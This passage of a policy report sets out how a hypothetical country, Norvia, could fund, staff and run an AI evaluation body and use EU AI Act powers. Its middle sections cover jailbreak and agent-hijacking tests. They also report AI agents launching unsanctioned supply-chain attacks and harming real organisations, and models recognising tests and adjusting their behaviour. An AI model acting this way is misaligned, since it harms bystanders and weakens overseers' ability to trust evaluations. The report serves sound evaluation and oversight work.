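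Model fees are also likely to grow fastest. If testers double the length of their tasks every five months, to match the rate AISI measured in cyber tests, and token use grows in proportion, each run will cost about 5.3 times as much after a year. Norvia's fees would rise from $6 million to about $32 million. Even if the price per token halved, they would reach about $16 million and exceed staff costs. Token use may grow more slowly than task length, since better models waste fewer steps, but testers would be unwise to count on that.

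The body could run each task 5 times rather than 20, which would cut the cost from $16 million to $4 million but make rare, dangerous behaviour easier to miss. Long tasks also take more staff time. Somebody has to build them, and an expert may need a week to complete one to give testers a human result to compare with the model's. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts of that length, so testers would probably also have to pay for another model to search them.

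Developers sometimes offer free or discounted use of their models, which is tempting when fees rise this fast. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That lab's job is to detect biological threats, but an evaluation body funded this way would owe much of its capacity to the firms it was testing, and they could withdraw their credits after an unwelcome finding. Norvia should budget to pay full price and treat any credits as a bonus.

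### Who should do the testing

Norvia could build all of this inside government, hire private evaluators, use existing national laboratories or share the work with allies. Most countries will probably combine these options.

An in-house team builds up knowledge from one model to the next and can handle secret information, but it is slow to set up and ministers can disrupt it. When the British government reorganised AISI's parent department in 2026, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such changes take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", as Computer Weekly reported.

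Ministers can also pressure an in-house team. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A government that wants a developer's investment, or is in a dispute with the company, has reasons to prefer a particular test result. A statute that gives the director a fixed term and requires the body to publish its findings would offer some protection.

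Conflicts of interest are another risk when staff come from developers or hope to join one. A tester who expects to apply to a company next year may soften a finding about its model without quite meaning to. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, MPs questioned an arrangement that let a former adviser to the Prime Minister chair ARIA, a public research funding agency, while working for Anthropic. ARIA doesn't test models for the government, but the same conflict could arise at a body that does.

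A ban on hiring from developers would shut out many of the people who know how to do the work. Norvia could instead require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, bar them from testing their former employer's models for a year or two, and impose a waiting period before they join a company whose models they have tested. Long waiting periods would deter good applicants unless the government paid staff during them.

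Private evaluators can start within weeks and already have experienced staff. The European Commission took this route for part of its work, inviting bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. But many evaluators also work for developers, and a government contract may be worth less to them than a developer's. Ownership can also be a problem. In 2025 the developer Meta bought 49% of Scale, which sells evaluations.

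Norvia could ask bidders to disclose all income from AI companies, and bar a firm from testing any model it has worked on for the developer. The contract should give the government the test tasks and full transcripts, so that its own staff or a second firm can repeat part of the work. A government with no technical staff would struggle to use those rights, or even to notice that a contractor had done a poor job.

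National laboratories already have secure buildings and cleared scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the US defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres' agreements with the government restrict other work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. The paper acknowledges that adding an assessor would take more time and money.

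Such a laboratory still depends on the ministry that funds it. If the defence ministry funds it and also wants to buy the model, the laboratory has a reason to please the ministry. Among smaller countries, Singapore similarly based its institute at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea placed its own inside a state electronics research institute. This saves money on buildings and administration, but a university may receive research grants from AI companies.

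Pooling helps most with work that every country would otherwise repeat. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and members have since run joint exercises, including one in ten languages. AISI publishes much of its testing software, including a widely used tool called Inspect, so Norvia wouldn't have to write its own. Five countries of Norvia's size could share one laboratory trial and one set of chips, which would save each about $3.7 million a year on the figures above. They couldn't easily share classified tasks, and each would still need people who knew its own hospitals and power grid.

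If one member supplies most of a pool's access, the whole pool can fail if that member is cut off, as Britain briefly was in September 2026. Shared software can also spread mistakes, because five institutes using the same faulty test will get the same wrong answer and may take their agreement as confirmation. Partners can reduce both risks by exchanging full transcripts rather than summaries and by having at least two members test each important model with different tools.

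If Norvia can afford only part of the budget, it should probably choose the tests and interpret the results in-house, and share or contract out the rest. A team of 15 could do the in-house work for about $5 million a year in staff costs. The government would then have people who could judge whether outside results were sound.

### Tests or national models

Many governments spend far more on building AI at home than on testing it. Canada's 2024 budget put C$2 billion into computing power, 40 times what it gave the AI safety institute. India spends about 0.2% of its national AI programme's budget on safe and trusted AI.

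Some critics argue that much of the money governments spend on training their own models would do more good if spent on tests. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so a country that spends a few hundred million will usually get a model worse than those its citizens can already use, perhaps even in their own language. A good test costs a few million at most. If it becomes well known, or if hospitals and ministries refuse to buy models that fail it, developers will spend their own money to do better on it. A small country could therefore influence foreign models without training any.

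This works better for some tests than others. Developers can usefully train towards a public test of Norvian medical knowledge. If they train towards a test of whether a model will deceive its users, the model may learn to pass the test and still deceive people elsewhere. Tests of dangerous abilities have to stay private to be useful, so they bring little of the publicity that the argument relies on.

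Defenders of national models reply that testing doesn't provide a replacement model when a foreign supplier cuts off access, as happened in June 2026. The British AI minister said "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" when the government announced its October package, which included £120 million for AISI and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. A country with no alternative may also hesitate to suspend a model that its own testers have found dangerous, because its hospitals would stop working properly without it. Engineers who have trained a model, even a mediocre one, are also the people an evaluation body most needs to hire.

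The reply supports domestic computing power more strongly than it supports training a national model from scratch. As a fallback, Norvia could run a foreign open-weight model on its own chips at a tiny fraction of the cost of training one, and its testers could use the same chips. The fallback would be some months behind the best hosted models, but a national model on Norvia's budget would probably be further behind.

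## Running the tests and judging what they show

Once Norvia's evaluation body has a model and staff to test it, it must still design a test that fits the hospitals' problem and interpret the result. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have both published enough detail to learn from. CAISI has tested several Chinese models without relying on their developers, as most importing countries would have to. AISI has had more cooperation, mainly from American companies.

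### Stating the threat and choosing tasks

An evaluation starts with a written statement of who might misuse the model, for what, and with what resources. Norvia might write that a criminal with basic IT training, a paid account and a known jailbreak could use the model to get from one stolen staff password to a hospital's patient records within a week. Testers would then start the model inside the network, since the criminal already has a password, and limit its time and money to fit the one-week period. Because the criminal has only basic training, a human may give the model simple help but can't rescue it when it gets stuck.

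The testers then choose tasks that resemble this attack. Short questions about hacking are quick to run and mark, but a model may know how an attack works and still fail to carry one out. A cyber range, a simulated network with machines, accounts and security flaws, is a closer match. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps.

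A score on such a range means little without a human baseline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Norvia could pay a few professional security testers to attack a copy of a hospital network without the model, and record how far each one got. Because its threat statement describes an attacker who is a near-beginner, Norvia should also recruit some near-beginners and give only half of them the model.

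CAISI mostly compares models with each other, which is cheaper than hiring experts. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. This finding is useful to a government that already knows what criminals did with Opus 4.6, but a government that never assessed Opus 4.6 learns only that the two models have similar abilities.

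Testers should choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts before they see any results. CAISI (2026) committed in advance to the benchmarks it would use to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that nobody could accuse it of keeping only those on which the model did badly.

### Getting the model to do its best

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a good example of how to set up an imported model. The centre downloaded the weights, ran them on cloud servers it controlled, and sent nothing to the developer, Z.ai. It chose a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings.

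CAISI then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced the results. A much lower score would have pointed to a fault in CAISI's setup. Any evaluation body has the resources to run this check. But both tests consisted of science or mathematics questions, so they would not reveal a fault in the software that lets a model act as an agent.

Small details in how a model is prompted can change its score a lot. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Developers have little reason to publish the prompt that makes their model best at breaking into networks, so testers have to search for it themselves.

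Testers must also decide how long to let an agent try. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, but an attacker with more money could use more. Norvia could rerun some of the failed tasks with two and then four times the token limit. If the model then solves some of them, the original score understates its ability.

GLM-5.2's capability scores are probably lower limits too. CAISI tested the model only with its built-in refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks.

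This work takes time that testers often lack. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said in July that they were getting far less time to study each model, while computing costs rose sharply. Hurried testers are likely to drop the slow experiments with prompts, tools and budgets first, so an overworked body may publish lower scores than a well-funded one would for the same model.

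### Testing the safeguards

The testers next try to get past the model's safeguards, after switching back on any they had removed. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a private set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with public jailbreaks. It tried 30 jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model, which is sensible because real attackers would also use the best one they could find.

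GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten realistic tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, without stating a criminal purpose. A body that had run only the first test would have reported fairly good safeguards, though a criminal could have got round them by not saying that the purpose was illegal.

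CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. The best jailbreak often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so measuring compliance alone would have exaggerated the danger. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. A detailed but wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure, so a biologist should read a sample of the answers before anyone raises an alarm. When a developer disputes a jailbreak, as with Fable 5 in June 2026, the full answers and exact settings are the best evidence for either side.

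Norvia's hospitals also risk agent hijacking because their model reads incoming letters. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the model follows them instead of the user's. CAISI tried 31 public attacks against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks and improving them. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. CAISI could therefore learn very little from the public attacks about how the model would withstand a persistent attacker.

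These safeguard results apply to GLM-5.2 run without extra filters. CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese ones with none added, which is a fair comparison for a hospital choosing between a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one. Z.ai's own hosted service might do better, and CAISI warns that tests of it could give different results.

### Comparing the scores

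CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and four other models show why the choice of benchmark matters. Each figure is a percentage, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** (public science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** (public software repairs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
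| **PortBench** (private software tasks) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| **CTF-Archive** (public hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| **ExploitBench** (public exploit tasks) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on the public software benchmark and by 36 points on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the public questions or similar ones, which would raise its public score. But leaked questions probably can't explain the whole gap, because PortBench also measures a different skill, rewriting programs in another language, and GLM-5.2 trailed badly on two public hacking benchmarks as well.

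CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

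DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months.

A government that relies on a single score can miss the ability it most needs to know about. Late in 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Norvia's health ministry should look at the hacking score.

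When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A model's behaviour in English may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in Norvian.

### When the tester's government has an interest

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. Its first major evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

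NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A country that imports American models might reasonably wonder whether the second remark also applies to its own reliance on them. The evaluation also covered price and popularity, which matter more for trade policy than for safety testing.

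A government with a commercial interest can get a convenient result without falsifying anything. It can choose benchmarks that suit its own companies' models, or spend longer fixing problems with those models than with a rival's. PortBench is useful because its questions are private, which protects them from leaking, but this also makes its results harder to trust because outsiders can't rerun the benchmark to check them.

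Some of CAISI's later findings are evidence against the suspicion of bias. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. It has also published its settings in enough detail for others to repeat the public tests. CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, which involved a second government, though the two governments have close ties.

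The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, warning that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report also recommends building an American alternative to them, so the committee has an interest of its own. The warning may still be right, but it would also apply to an American model. Norvia could rerun CAISI's public benchmarks, add private tasks, and put American and Chinese models through the same tests.

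UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026, before Moonshot AI published the weights. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing. The best models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

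### Tests with the developer's help

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. By July three more closed models had completed it, and the range was becoming too easy a test to tell the best models apart. AISI built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

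OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

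AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so they measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Thesis9 adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the error alone wasn't enough for an attack to succeed. Even so, the results don't show that the model would get into a hospital whose security team was monitoring the network, though Norvia might conclude that a small hospital with no night-time monitoring has a serious problem.

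A model's ability to attack a network is separate from its tendency to attack targets nobody asked it to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI ran simulations to test whether it would carry out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The model was supposed only to complete a cyber test, but it carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Its methods included creating fake identities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

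AISI had good reason to simulate the whole outside world with other language models. In the July tests in which agents reached real systems, it had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet. Simulation protects bystanders, but it may also help a model guess that its environment isn't real.

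### How much uncertainty to report

Scores from a few attempts can be very imprecise. If a model succeeds once in ten independent attempts, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best model in the comparison succeeded in seven of ten attempts, which is consistent with a rate from 35% to 93%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attacks on the Zero Energy network, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed there at least 78% of the time. Those 12 runs give little information about how it would perform on other networks.

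The usual margins of error also leave out differences between laboratories. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench with a standard error of 0.9 points, which would normally put the true figure between about 19.6% and 23.2%. The joint test with AISI later gave the same model 24%, presumably because of a difference in setup or scoring. An evaluation body should therefore run important tests in more than one setup and report all the scores.

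Officials are most likely to misread a test that produces no dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p on each attempt. The chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value above which such a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a bound close to 3/n when n is large.

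After 300 clean attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The model could still give about 100 dangerous answers in every 10,000 attempts, and a popular model may receive that many attempts within minutes. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts. At $500 each, the figure in Norvia's budget for a long agent run, those attempts would cost $15 million.

Norvia's budget allows 20 attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks. If the model fails all 20 attempts at one task, it could still have a success rate of about 14% on that task. If Norvia saves money by making only five attempts and the model fails them all, its success rate could be about 45%.

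The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent and that the testers' attempts resemble the attackers'. Repeating prompts can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose testers use 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way. They have 300 results but only 30 independent ones, so the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

Real attackers respond to refusals rather than sending prompts at random. They change the wording, or split the job into harmless-looking pieces and ask for each one from a different account. When one attacker finds a jailbreak that works nine times in ten, thousands of others can copy it, so the success rate can go from nearly zero to 90% in a day with no change to the model. The 3/n bound only describes how often the tested prompts would work if sent again. To assess the risk from other prompts, testers have to search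 for new attacks as hard as attackers would.

A report that Norvia's lawyers could use would give the model's version, the access level, the number of attempts and successes, the safeguards in place and the human baseline. "In 3 of 20 attempts, a trainee using an ordinary account reached patient records on a copy of the network" is easier to act on than "elevated risk". Whether three successes justify an order depends on the wording of the law.

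### Checking which model people are using

A test result may not apply to the model that the hospitals use. The provider may have updated it, or a reseller may run a cheaper, compressed version. A statistical method called model equality testing can detect many such changes from the model's outputs alone.

The testers send the same prompts, say 25, to the service and to a reference copy of the model, with the same settings. They collect about ten answers to each prompt from each source, because a model's answers vary between attempts. A computer then measures whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the source labels on the answers thousands of times and measures the difference after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the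 testers conclude that the two sources probably serve different models or versions.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced the method under that name in 2024 and tried it on companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave outputs measurably different from those of Meta's published weights. With an average of ten answers to each prompt, the method typically detected about three quarters of the changes the researchers had made on purpose.

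The method works best for open-weight models, because the testers can run the published weights themselves and use them as the reference. If Norvia's hospitals rented GLM-5.2 from a reseller, the evaluation body could check whether the reseller's version matched the one it had tested. A mismatch might have a harmless cause, such as a different type of chip, so the testers would need to repeat some of the safety tests to find out whether it matters.

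Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a hosted model. The body can save a large set of answers on the day it tests the model and compare new answers with them every week. It can also compare the answers its own account receives with those a hospital's account receives, in case the provider treats the two differently. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause might be the model, a filter or the provider's hidden instructions. Even if the answers still looked the same, the body couldn't confirm which weights the company was serving.

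A match doesn't prove that two models are identical, because they could give the same answers to 25 ordinary prompts and behave quite differently when a prompt names a particular ministry. A weekly check with a 5% threshold would also raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed, so the testers should repeat a positive result before they contact the hospitals.

When a real change appears, the body should rerun a small set of its most informative tasks, then the full evaluation if those scores change much. It should do the same when the provider gives the model new tools or somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the exact version they tested even after a newer one replaces it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a different score comes from the new model or from a change in the test.

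### Why a dangerous model may pass

Weak elicitation is probably the most common cause of false reassurance. Testers can check for it by giving the model more time, better tools and several kinds of prompt, and by reading failed attempts to see how close it came. At access level AL1, they can use the model's written reasoning to tell whether it refused a task or couldn't do it, and a helpful-only version removes most refusals. At AL2, log-probabilities make rare successes easier to detect. At AL3, testers can fine-tune the model towards any goal they choose, which can bring out abilities that prompts miss, including those the model holds back on purpose. They can also read transcripts of the developer's own tests to see whether its engineers got better results.

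Leaked test questions usually make a model look more capable than it is, which can raise a false alarm. They can also give false reassurance, because a model that has memorised the right refusals to a public safety test may score well and still comply when the same requests are reworded. Testers can rewrite public questions and see whether the score changes, or use private ones, as CAISI does with PortBench. AL1 gives only general information about the training data. At AL2, log-probabilities can show that a model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test, which suggests it may have seen the test in training. At AL3, a detailed breakdown of the training data could help confirm whether it did.

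Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. AISI's December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, also covers this finding. The test looked at whether the model behaved properly, and because the model so often considered that it might be in a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use, such as in a hospital. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the American level within months.

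The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently. People often wonder whether someone is watching and then do what they would have done anyway. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states during the company's own behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

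With AL1 access, testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but it may do so without writing that down. With AL3 access, they can examine the model's internal signals, try to suppress those linked to being tested, and compare its behaviour with and without them. They could do this on any open-weight model today, though the change might also damage other parts of the model. More realistic tests should help, as should comparing test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

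A developer may argue that bad behaviour in a test doesn't count because the model knew that nothing was real. AISI investigated this possibility after the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that attacked Norvia's hospitals because it wrongly believed it was in a test could do as much damage as one that knew the attack was real.

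## Using the EU's powers to inspect, restrict and recall models

The EU's AI Act is the main law for acting on test findings about general-purpose models among jurisdictions that import them. Article 88 gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, and the Commission delegates this work to its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products on sale, can ask the Commission to use its powers.

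According to European Commission guidance, the rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. American and Chinese developers therefore have the same duties as European ones.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These harms include cyber attacks, chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

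Under EU law, a systemic risk must come from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, rights or society. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces the full definition.

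Article 51 provides a simpler test, which presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Engineers usually estimate this number as 6 × the weights the model uses per token × the tokens in its training data. A model that uses 200 billion weights per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

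The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, measured abilities, number of users and access to tools. This power is useful because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it much of the large model's ability with far less computation.

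### Requesting information and testing a model

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request.

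Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Office can do this to check whether a company has complied, if the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. If it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model without first requesting documents. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software use it) or by other technical means, including source code.

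The Act doesn't define how deep this access should go, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can include the weights, the servers that host the model, tools to inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs, and everything the company's own employees can use. This would allow testing at AL3, the deepest access level.

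The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a provider can't delay thousands of agent runs with a slow connection. It can make the provider switch off logging where the evaluation needs confidentiality. This helps keep test questions secret, although the testers would still have to trust the provider to switch off every log.

The EU's Code of Practice also uses the word "appropriate", but for the access that companies signing the Code promise to outside evaluators who test their models as part of the company's own risk assessment. Its guideline of 20 business days covers only time, so how deep the access should go is more open to dispute. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it meets its legal duties, but an Article 92 demand applies whether or not the company has signed.

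The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between them in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, which is probably sensible because many private evaluators also work for developers. The provider can object to an expert's appointment but can't veto it.

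### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Article 93 covers three kinds of measure. The Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second of these explicitly requires an evaluation. Like any Article 93 measure, a restriction, withdrawal or recall has to be "necessary and appropriate", but the article sets no further condition. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before upholding the most severe measure in the law.

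For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking back or disabling what users already have. The difference matters mainly for open-weight models, because developers can stop offering downloads themselves but can't recall existing copies. The provider of a hosted model can do both by closing access.

A provider can avoid an imposed measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. For example, it might commit to blocking a jailbreak within three days and limiting the model's hacking tools until then. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them. Commitments may often be quicker than a contested order, and they make use of the provider's knowledge of its own model. But a provider could use the negotiations to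 keep selling a dangerous model for a few more weeks.

### Fines, hearings and court review

Article 93 measures are formally requests, so the main penalty for ignoring one is a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A start-up with almost no revenue could be fined up to €15 million.

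The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Stan points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

A model provider has a right to be heard before the Commission adopts a measure against it, and again before a fine. Article 94, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives model providers the procedural rights in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before adopting it. In an urgent case, the Commission can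 act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Before the Commission fines a company, it sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company also receives the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file, apart from the Commission's internal papers, if they agree not to show it to the company.

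According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the EU's courts can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a company that wants to keep its model on the market during the case has to ask the court for a temporary order.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, which may help it learn of future incidents sooner.

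On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in the EU, inferred from the requests that the Office expected companies to have their documents ready.

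*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said one set of questions covered safety and security and another covered copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, later listed the topics as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

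On 11 September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He said this would happen only in extreme cases and announced no measure against any company. The statement still showed developers that the Commission considered its strongest power usable.

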